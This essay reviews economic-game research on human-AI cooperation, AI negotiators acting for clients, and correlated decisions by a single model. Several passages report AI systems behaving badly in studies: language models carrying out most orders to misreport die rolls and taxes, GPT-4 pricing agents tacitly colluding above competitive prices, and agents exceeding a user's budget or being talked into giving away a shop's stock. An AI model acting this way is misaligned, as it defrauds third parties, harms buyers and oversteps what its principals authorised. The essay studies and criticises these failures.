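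The money returned in the trust game is better evidence that people care less about a partner who uses a machine. Receivers decide how much to return if the sender trusts them, so they don't need to predict the sender's choice. Participants still returned less when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust, even though a person bore the loss. In some groups, a random draw had given ChatGPT the decision, so that person hadn't chosen to use it.

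Making the two choices side by side may have encouraged participants to treat the cases differently. Dvorak and colleagues found no penalty when other participants couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. These participants played much as people did with a human partner, even though they thought that many others would delegate.

### Partners who might be using AI

Even the possibility that others are getting advice from an AI can reduce cooperation. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, recruited 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool. The main comparison was between two groups of about 80 people who couldn't use AI themselves. One group knew that the other players couldn't use it either, and the second knew that some of them might.

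In a single round of the public goods game, average contributions were 9.53 out of 20 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might, a drop of 22%. The participants also played a weakest-link game, in which each of four players has 20 hours to divide between a private project and a group project. A player earns

20 − (own hours in the group project) + 1.6 × (the smallest number of hours anyone put in).

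If everyone puts in 20 hours, each player earns 32 and nobody can gain by doing less. Atella-Suri and Kube predicted that access to AI would raise effort here, because good advice would point to this outcome. Instead, average effort fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4.

Participants felt less close to players who might use AI. In the public goods game, they also thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate, 6.61 tokens instead of 8.64. Their own view of the appropriate contribution changed much less, from 7.26 to 6.47 tokens, and that difference could be due to chance.

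The advice AIs actually give depends on the model. When the researchers described the public goods game to ChatGPT 5.3 Instant 100 times, it recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything 54 times and nothing 43 times.

The result for contributions is only just significant, on a one-sided test. Another possible explanation is that participants resented a rule that let others use AI but not them. Such resentment might explain why uncertainty reduced cooperation in Bonn but not in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, where every participant had a turn with AI support.

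In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) placed 236 participants in public goods groups of three people and one computer program. They told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was a person. Over ten rounds, the label made no significant difference to contributions, and a further test ruled out an average effect of more than 5 tokens out of 100. By comparison, the drop in Bonn was about 11% of each player's tokens.

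Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label didn't matter because players saw only the group's total contribution, not the AI's. But players in Bonn couldn't see individual contributions either. A more likely explanation is that players in the repeated game soon learned how their group behaved, while those in Bonn had only their expectations. If so, the penalty may shrink as people gain experience with AI partners.

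### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

An AI's conduct can also reduce the machine penalty, although the most generous conduct doesn't reduce it most. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 Chinese students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 10. Before each choice, each player sent their partner two messages.

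The AI partners were copies of GPT-4, each given one of three sets of instructions. "Cooperative" agents were told to care about both players' payoffs, and "selfish" agents only about their own. "Fair" agents were told to care about fairness and their partner's feelings, but to give more weight to their own interests. Each kind of partner played with 144 students. Half of the students knew whether they were playing with people or machines.

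| Partner | Agreed to cooperate | Students who broke the agreement | Agents that broke it | Students' cooperation compared with human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75.5% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 3.8 points lower |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 26.5 points lower |

Multiplying the rate of agreement by the share of students who kept their word gives a rough estimate of how often students cooperated. By this estimate, they made and kept an agreement in about 41% of rounds with people, 38% with fair agents, 26% with cooperative agents and 17% with selfish agents. Fair agents came close to the human level because they reached more agreements, even though students broke their word to them more often than to people.

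The students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and fairer than the fair agents, yet they were more willing to betray them. A student who defects against an agent that always cooperates gains 10 points, and the agent loses 60. Wang and colleagues argue that fair agents did better because, like people, they sometimes withdrew their cooperation. They found that students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, but this doesn't show that breaking promises helps, because the fair agents also had different instructions and wrote different messages.

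The claim that fair agents match people also needs some caution. The 3.8-point difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with a penalty of up to 13 points. In addition, the sessions with fair agents took place in Xi'an and the other sessions with labeled partners in Kunming, so differences between the students could have affected the results. In the other half of the experiment, students knew only that they might meet people or machines, and the sessions with human partners and with fair agents both took place in Xi'an. Cooperation differed by only 2.2 points between those sessions, which gives the claim some support.

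If a developer wants people to cooperate with an AI, this is a reason to make it respond to betrayal as people do, but not a reason to copy the average human rate of cooperation or of broken promises. Fair agents broke far fewer agreements than the students did.

### A higher moral standard or a different one

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues tested whether people apply the same moral rules to humans and machines, using a dilemma in which sacrificing one person would save several others. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to make the sacrifice, and blamed a robot more than a human for not making it. Atella-Suri and Kube cite more recent evidence that people sometimes expect AI to be more utilitarian than humans.

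Whether this different standard is higher depends on the moral theory. A utilitarian would say that participants demanded better conduct from the robot, while someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person would say they demanded worse. The demand doesn't seem to carry over to expectations in economic games. A utilitarian player would contribute everything to a public good, yet participants in Bonn expected slightly lower contributions from groups that might use AI.

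In the dictator game, people hold an AI to a somewhat higher standard than a person, because they are less tolerant of small gifts from an AI. On the rating scale, zero separates appropriate gifts from inappropriate ones. The smallest gift rated above zero is £4 from a person and £5 from an AI, although a £4 gift from an AI is rated so close to zero that the boundary is uncertain.

### Public expectations as a third standard

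Public expectations differ from average behavior. The average human gift, £2.80, falls between two amounts that participants rated as inappropriate. Interpolating between those ratings gives a score of about −0.2 for a person and −0.4 for an AI. An AI that copied average human play would therefore do something that people disapprove of in each other and disapprove of more in a machine.

Expectations also differ from what moral theories require. If an AI receives £10 for itself, as the instructions said, but gets no benefit from it, giving it all to the recipient would produce the most welfare and do the most for the worse-off party. Participants rated giving everything away well below an equal split. They may have applied a familiar rule for dividing money between people without considering whether the AI had any use for its share.

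Public expectations can serve as a separate standard, an injunctive norm for machines. This norm adds little as a target in the dictator game, because the most appropriate gift is the same for an AI as for a person. It is more useful as a minimum, and as a warning that people may object to an AI's choice even when they would accept the same choice from a person. It also matters for predictability, since people base plans on what they expect machines to do.

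### What surveys cannot justify

A survey can show that people disapprove of something an AI does, but not that the AI is wrong to do it. Expectations of machines are an especially weak basis for a moral rule when they rest on false beliefs, as when participants mistrusted a version of ChatGPT that always cooperated. A developer could often do more good by correcting such a belief than by building an AI to fit it.

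The rating method is also limited because people can misjudge what others will answer. In Bonn, when nobody could use AI, participants on average considered 7.26 tokens an appropriate contribution but thought that others would say 8.64. The possibility that others were using AI changed these guesses more than it changed participants' own views. A survey of perceived norms could therefore seem to show a change in public opinion when what changed was mostly people's guesses about it. The bonus may also favor the equal split, which is an easy answer for strangers to agree on.

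People who rate a choice usually don't have to live with it. Niszczota and Antoniou mention a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people agreed that a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver to save more lives but didn't want to own such a car. Their answers as members of the public conflicted with their wishes as customers, and the survey results couldn't establish which should count. Similarly, the machine penalty shows that many people treat others worse for using AI, but it doesn't justify doing so.

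This evidence also comes from a narrow range of countries. Niszczota and Antoniou studied the dictator game only in Britain and the ultimatum game only in the United States, so differences between the countries could partly explain the different results. Dvorak and colleagues also recruited in Britain, and Atella-Suri and Kube at a German university. The Chinese students are the main exception, but they played a game rather than rating what an AI should do. Niszczota and Antoniou call for studies in non-Western and less developed countries, where attitudes toward AI may differ. British ratings can't predict, for example, whether the Au of Papua New Guinea would feel as indebted for a gift from a machine as for one from a person.

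## When an AI decides on someone else's behalf

The British participants who rated an AI's gifts in the dictator game read that the AI would keep whatever it didn't give away. AI systems that shop, sell and bargain usually handle a user's money instead, so the user pays for the AI's generosity. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran a shop in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. A shopkeeper who gives away all of the owner's goods has failed at the job, even though giving away everything in the dictator game would be remarkably generous.

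### Generosity with a principal's money

Someone who gives a stranger $2.80 out of $10 both chooses the gift and pays for it. When an agent, meaning anyone who acts for a principal, chooses a gift, the principal pays. The size of the gift is therefore not evidence that the agent is generous or greedy. A sports club treasurer who gives a tenth of the club's funds to a passerby has been careless with other people's money, however much the passerby needed it. If the members voted for the gift, they are the ones who were generous.

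Fehr and Schmidt's model gives little guidance to an agent acting for a client. In the model, guilt affects only players who have more money than someone else, and an agent who passes all the money on to a client doesn't have more than anyone. GPT-4o's high guilt weight comes from games it played for itself, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o would divide a client's money.

The human averages have the same limitation. Dictators divided their own money, so their gifts don't show what people do with someone else's money, let alone what they should do.

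### The duties of human agents

Lawyers and courts developed rules for people who handle other people's affairs long before AI agents existed. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often consult, an agent has a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. A loyal agent doesn't take a secret commission from the other side, or represent both sides without their consent. The agent also has a duty of care, which means being as careful, competent and diligent as agents normally are in similar circumstances.

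Suppose a real estate agent receives two offers for a client's house, $300,000 from a young family and $320,000 from an investor. The agent breaks the duty of care by forgetting to read the second offer, and the duty of loyalty by hiding it because the family seems more deserving. The client may well prefer to sell to the family, but can only make that choice after hearing about both offers.

The duty of care is one of the few standards that depend partly on how people typically behave. The relevant people are competent agents doing the same kind of work, so how students divide $10 in an economic game has no bearing on how carefully a broker should read a contract.

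Professional codes limit what an agent may do out of loyalty to a client. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side or help a client commit fraud. The National Association of Realtors' code of ethics puts the client's interests first but requires honesty toward everyone. The lawyers' rules allow some bluffing because, according to the official comment, negotiators don't ordinarily take a claim about the lowest acceptable settlement as a statement of fact. A lawyer can therefore insist that a client won't settle for less than $50,000 when the client would, but can't deny that the client's roof leaks. Neither code requires the agent to offer the other side an equal share.

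An AI doesn't owe these duties itself, because the *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A court can't make a model pay damages, and no professional body can take away its license. The people who build and deploy AI agents therefore have to design them to show the loyalty and honesty that lawsuits and licensing encourage in humans.

### People acting through other people

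If the relevant comparison is with human agents, researchers can measure how people behave when they decide for someone else. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals either repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

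People give strangers more than a quarter of a windfall when they make the decision themselves, but sometimes almost none of it when they hire someone to decide. A developer who wanted an AI agent to share as people do would have to choose between these results. The second may not reflect a considered view of what agents owe their principals, because a principal who hires a stingy agent gets the money without making the selfish choice, and the agent can feel that they are only carrying out orders.

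Delegation doesn't always make people stingier. Ezquerra and Kujal (2019), in *Deciding to Delegate*, let people either make the decision themselves or pass it to an agent. Nearly half kept the decision, and recipients got less from them than from the agents. People who most want to keep the money may also be the least willing to delegate.

Delegation also protects people from blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a dictator, a potential delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points, and each point was worth about $2.40. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair one gave the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The dictator could choose a split or leave the choice to the delegate. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the others.

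The table shows the average number of points receivers took after an unfair split. In another version of the experiment, the dictator could leave the choice to a computerized die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

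Dictators seem to have expected this, since only 17% delegated when receivers couldn't punish anyone, compared with 56% when receivers could. When punishment was possible, delegating also earned dictators the most, an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split themselves and 4.73 for the unfair one. When the game lasted ten rounds, delegation became more common, and receivers didn't become more willing to blame the dictator.

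Nobody in this experiment delegated to an AI. If people see an AI as another decision-maker, its user might escape most of the blame for a mean offer, as dictators did when a delegate chose. The user would escape less blame if people see the AI as a device, like the die. Either way, a person who wants to treat others badly has a reason to let an agent do it, and a standard for AI agents has to account for this.

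### Delegating dishonesty

AI models have sometimes put loyalty to the people they act for ahead of honesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, most of which used a die-rolling task. Participants privately saw ten rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn the most by reporting a six every time.

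About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they specified what the machine should report for each possible roll. About half were honest when they picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine. Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The rates were nearly the same in two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants.

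Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the lie. It is hard to deny cheating after writing "if I roll a 2, report a 6", but a person who turns a dial toward profit can leave the method to the machine. The dial may exaggerate the difference a little, since people could choose a middle setting without knowing what the machine would do. But many real instructions to AI agents are similarly vague. A user can ask for the best possible price without asking the agent to lie, and may not ask afterward whether it did.

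In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask machines for significantly more than they asked of humans. The agents differed much more than the instructions did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them for complying. They also gave the instructions to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

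In a similar experiment on taxes, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models obeyed about 95% of such instructions in the die-rolling task and about 60% in the tax task.

Warnings made the models obey less often. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity was less effective. But developers can't easily write a specific ban for every task in advance. The four models are now old, and their rates don't describe current models, but a developer can run the same test on a new one.

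Here the human average is useful as a minimum but would be a mistake as a target. People refused most orders to cheat even though refusing cost them money, and these models would have been better agents if they had refused as often. But an AI that copied human agents would still carry out at least a quarter of such orders. Loyalty doesn't excuse that, because an agent's duties to a principal don't include fraud.

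Competition may not reward honest agents either. In a further experiment, principals could choose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Playing for itself and advising a person

A model may also play differently depending on whose money is at stake. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in the ultimatum game with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or an AI. The researchers asked for an answer 50 times in each situation, and also asked for the smallest share a responder should accept.

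The first and last columns below are averages over all situations. The middle column is the researchers' estimate of how much the offer changed when the model advised a person.

| Model | Average offer | Change when advising | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33% | −13 points | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | −1 point | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | −10 points | 0.2% |
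| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | −5 points | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | −72 points | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | +1 point | 47% |

Four of the six models offered significantly less when advising a person than when playing for themselves. For the other two, Gemma and Mistral, the difference could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 changed the most. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that in a $10 game against another AI, it offered about 92% of the money when playing for itself but only 20% when advising. Someone who tested the model only in the usual way, by letting it play for itself, would have concluded that it was far too generous to trust with a client's money.

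However, the instructions also differed in another way. When the model played for itself, the researchers told it that it had $10 to distribute. When it advised a person, that person asked for help with "an economic problem". That phrase could lead a model to give the textbook answer, which is to offer almost nothing, regardless of whose money it is. A cleaner test would describe the task in the same words in both cases.

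DeepSeek, Mistral and both Llama models offered smaller shares when the sum at stake was larger, as villagers in northeast India had done. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed, and Gemma advised people to give away larger shares as the sum grew.

Araujo and Uhlig calculated what share of the best possible payoff each model's proposals would have lost. They assumed that a person accepts any offer of at least 25%, and that an AI accepts any offer that meets the minimum the same model had named. Under these assumptions, every model would have lost a large share of what its clients could have earned. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be polite is part of the cause, which is plausible for models that offered more than half.

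But some of the worst advice was too greedy. GPT-5 mini, which came closest to textbook play, recommended that clients facing another person offer less than 4% on average. If people reject anything below 25%, clients who took this advice would have lost 92% of what they could have earned. DeepSeek recommended that clients facing an AI offer about 10%, whatever the stakes. Its own minimum as a responder in the same situation was higher, so a copy of it would have rejected every offer and left the client with nothing.

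The calculation is crude because real people have different cutoffs. Still, it shows why a model that takes only its client's money into account isn't necessarily a good agent, since the duty of care includes finding out what the other side is likely to accept.

### AI negotiators

Bargaining in several rounds is a better test of an agent than a single offer, and strong models can do it well. *PieArena* (2026) used cases from business school courses to compare language models with people, including 167 sessions at an elite business school. GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), from Google DeepMind, put 216 people and several leading models into the same trading games. People and models gained about the same overall, but the models traded more conservatively. Specialized statistical programs earned more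 than either by making aggressive proposals, although other players often rejected them.

If these models had been bargaining for clients, matching human results would have earned the clients less than they could have gotten. An agent that matches an average human offer also gets its client less than it could, since the people behind that average weren't especially good at the game.

An AI negotiating for a client can serve that client better by being warm than by being aggressive. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents tended to get better results, while aggressive ones more often ended up with no deal. Because courtesy toward the other side can serve the client, an observer can't tell from an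 agent's friendliness whether it cares about the other side or is good at its job.

Other experiments found failures of both skill and care. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side valued. The agents understood it but didn't reliably use it to get better terms. Their conversations could look like careful bargaining, but the opening offers largely determined the outcome.

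A more basic failure is accepting a deal that leaves the principal worse off than no deal. On December 5, 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported on a Yale study of bargaining among five leading models, without naming them or giving results. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a tournament of exactly the same size and is probably the same research. Each of five models played as buyer and as seller against every model. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, and in some cases no price could suit both. The models sometimes agreed to prices beyond these limits, and they failed to walk away when no worthwhile deal existed.

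Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's AI agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 and then agreed to pay $900. The discount might count as success in a test of bargaining skill, but the agent spent $400 more than its user had agreed to. A human agent who did this would be exceeding their authority.

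Weaker agents cost their users money in less obvious ways. In the Stanford research, buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than they would have if the two agents had been equally capable. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, also found that more capable models gained more and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off.

An agent can also fail by searching too little. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, reports that Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instructions were vague and checking product details had an artificial cost. Some of these choices may have been sensible, since a person might reasonably stop looking when the search costs more than it saves.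 But a user who thinks the agent has compared every product would want to know that it hasn't.

Even a skilled and diligent agent needs to know what the person it represents wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes and sent an agent to trade for them. Employees also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users. The choice of model also affected the results more than the instructions did, so telling a weak agent to bargain hard may not help its user much.

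### A £100 ultimatum for a client

The ultimatum game shows when playing like the average person happens to serve a client well. Suppose an AI proposes how to divide £100 on behalf of a client who wants as much money as possible, and the responder is a person. The acceptance rates in the table are assumptions, chosen to resemble how people often respond.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Client's expected income | Responder's expected income |
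|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 98% | £49 | £49 |
| £40 | 90% | £54 | £36 |
| £20 | 50% | £40 | £10 |

If the AI offers £40, the client has a 90% chance of keeping £60, for an expected £54. This is the best of the three offers and also the average offer that people make. The AI doesn't need to care about fairness to choose it, because the responder's willingness to reject low offers makes them worth less to the client.

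The result depends on the client's attitude to risk and on the acceptance rates. A client who dislikes risk might prefer to offer £50. If the client values an amount of money at its square root, for example, offering £40 is worth 6.97 and offering £50 is worth 6.93, so the two are almost equally good. And if more than 67.5% of responders would accept £20, offering £20 would earn the client more than £54 on average.

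Using an agent might itself raise that rate. Bartling and Fischbacher mention a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy in which proposers earned more when they could pay a delegate to make unfair offers. Responders were more willing to accept these offers, perhaps because rejecting them would also have cost the delegate their pay. An AI gets no pay, so responders would not have this reason to accept its unfair offers.

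Now suppose the responder is an AI that accepts any offer above zero. Offering one penny leaves the client with £99.99, while offering the human average of £40 leaves only £60. The average is a good offer for the client only if the responder might refuse a lower one.

Real models can differ widely in the smallest share they will accept. GPT-5 mini's minimum averaged 0.23%, or 23 pence out of £100. Mistral 7B's averaged 47%, so it would often refuse £40. An offer set at the human average would be higher than necessary for GPT-5 mini and too low for Mistral 7B.

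In this example, the AI uses human data only to predict what the responder will accept, and the client's wishes determine what the AI should aim for. If the responder isn't human, the AI needs data about that responder instead.

### Loyalty to one side or fairness to both

An AI may still be wrong to offer a machine a penny, particularly if a person will receive it. One view is that an agent should get as much as it legally can for its principal. The other side can hire its own loyal agent, and then either side can refuse a bad deal. A principal who ends up with too much can give some of it away, but can't easily recover money that an agent gave away without permission. An agent that tries to make everyone happy is also easy to exploit, as the newsroom shop was.

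This view depends on the other side having an agent of similar ability. If the responder's AI accepts any offer, the person it represents gets almost nothing from an agreement that a competent agent would have refused. Courts have already dealt with bargains between faulty machines. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency platform had no right to reverse trades that a software failure had caused to go through at about 250 times the market price. The trader hadn't knowingly exploited the mistake, because its program had traded automatically. An agent that knowingly exploits the other side's mistake would have a weaker defense, both legally and morally.

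Maximizing the principal's payoff also doesn't determine how the money should be split. An agent can help its principal by making a commitment, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960. If the responder's AI is known to reject any offer below £60, the proposer does best to offer £60 and keep £40. If the proposer's AI has already committed to offering £1, the responder does best to accept it. Two loyal agents could therefore agree on almost any split, depending on which committed first, or get nothing if both committed. Two principals who foresaw this might prefer agents that start from an equal split.

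The opposite view is that an agent should be equally fair to both sides, as a mediator is. But then a client who pays for help would get a neutral party without knowing it. The AI may also know too little to judge what is fair. Project Swap's agents knew only roughly which books their own users liked, and an agent usually knows even less about the needs of the person on the other side.

Many people share money when they decide for themselves, so an AI that assumes every client wants as much money as possible may misrepresent some of them. But that doesn't justify giving away the human average on a client's behalf, because clients differ and many people give nothing. The AI also can't simply infer a client's values from how they delegate. Principals in the experiments by Hamman and colleagues got more selfish results through agents than by deciding themselves, and those in the experiments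 by Köbis and colleagues preferred dishonest agents. An AI that learned from such choices could end up treating others worse than its client would in person.

The stronger position is that an agent should pursue its principal's interests without lying or exploiting a mistake it knows the other side is making. Within those limits, the principal should decide how generous to be, and an AI can make that decision easier by stating what generosity would cost. In the £100 example, it could explain that offering £40 will probably earn the client the most. Offering £50 instead would, on average, cost the client £5 and give the other person £13 more, and some clients would gladly pay that.

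## When one model makes very many decisions

An agent that bargains hard for one client affects whoever is on the other side. If a single model bargains for a million clients, its habits also affect prices and what people come to see as normal. A landlord who distrusts tenants with unusual jobs does limited harm, because those tenants can rent from someone else. If most landlords rely on the same model and it shares that distrust, those tenants may have nowhere else to go. The human averages from economic games leave this out, because each player made a few choices that affected only a few other people.

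### A million errors at once

Suppose that a million people each make one decision, with a 1% chance of getting it wrong. On average, they make 10,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is

√(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 100.

The total number of errors almost always falls between 9,700 and 10,300. Now suppose that one model makes all million decisions, with a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every one of them wrong and a 99% chance of no errors. The average is still 10,000 errors, but the standard deviation is about 99,500.

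These are correlated decisions, which go right or wrong together because the same model makes them. Most real cases fall somewhere between the two extremes. If each of *n* decisions has error rate *p*, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]).

For the million decisions, a correlation of 0.0001 raises the standard deviation from 100 to about 1,000, and a correlation of 0.01 raises it to almost 10,000. In a trial of 300 decisions, a correlation of 0.0001 would raise the standard deviation by only 1.5%, so a developer could easily miss the problem before release.

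Whether correlated errors do more harm depends on what the decisions are about. If the model miscalculates small refunds, the expected loss is the same whether or not the errors are correlated. But if it recommends the wrong medicine, other doctors can help 10,000 patients much more easily than a million. Correlation also has an advantage, because a developer who finds the flaw can correct every copy of the model at once, which nobody can do with a million people.

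The error may also harm the same person repeatedly. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If they err independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all use the same model and it gives them the same answer, the chance is 1 in 5. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) discusses this problem, which Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call systemic exclusion and Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call outcome homogenization. The problem can arise even if the model is at least as accurate as the people it replaces.

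Human employers' decisions aren't fully independent either, since shared prejudices have kept whole groups of people out of work. The fair baseline for the correlation among a model's decisions is therefore the correlation among human decisions, not zero.

A developer could restore some variety by having the model randomize. This makes sense for borderline job applicants, because each application would give them a fresh chance. It makes less sense for gifts in the dictator game. A model that reproduced the whole human distribution would give half to one recipient and nothing to the next for no reason, whereas one that always gives half at least treats them alike.

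### Two firms hiring with one algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal times, whereas the farming analogy implies that it is good until something unexpected happens.

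In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates using its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the second candidate in that ranking. With a new ranking, it would have an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

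Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

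A small example shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 points to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.5 for human evaluators, who put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and 0.46 for the algorithm, which does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

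| The firm uses | Other firm uses people | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but if both use it they get 6.18 each, instead of the 6.21 each would get if neither did.

The loss in this example is under half a percent, and it occurs only when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59% and 61% of the time. If the algorithm does better than that, both firms gain by sharing it. The theorem guarantees that a harmful level of accuracy exists, but it doesn't show that real algorithms are likely to have it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

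Average quality doesn't measure the harm to a good applicant whom every firm rejects. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat this harm separately and warn against assuming that greater accuracy makes up for it. For hiring, it seems the more serious of the two objections.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Pricing models that act alike can give sellers power over a whole market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 run competing firms for 300 rounds. Each copy set a price every round after seeing both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The researchers told each copy to maximize its firm's long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or say that the rival was a machine, and the copies could communicate only through their prices.

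The competitive price in this market is about 1.47. If both firms charge it, neither can earn more that round by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.69 when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed only profit, and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price.

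The copies tended to answer a price cut with their own cuts, which faded over several rounds. Such retaliation makes undercutting less attractive. The researchers also tested whether trying to avoid price wars kept prices high. They returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a copy's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the copy then charged substantially more.

The pattern persisted with newer models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the instructions that stressed profit, prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

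Lu and colleagues used the same market to compare GPT-4o with their two retrained versions. Each average comes from the final rounds of only three runs.

| Sellers | Instructions that stress profit | Instructions that mention undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested versions | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two universalizing versions | 1.64 | 1.44 |

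Lu and colleagues consider the low prices of the universalizing version consistent with its Kantian training. But the formula behind that training implies that a seller should charge more than a selfish one would, because two sellers who charge the same price earn the most at the monopoly price. The retrained model may instead have picked up a broader moral outlook that includes buyers, or the result may be an accident of a small experiment.

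### Who pays for cooperation

Two sellers with these choices are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where keeping the price high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. GPT-4o's readiness to cooperate made it look considerate in the laboratory version, but the same disposition in a market makes buyers pay more.

Under the demand formula that Fish and colleagues used, the sellers' combined profit rises from 44.6 to 67.5 per round if both move from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Buyers' surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they did pay, falls from 71.5 to 32.7. The buyers' loss of about 39 is larger than the sellers' gain of about 23.

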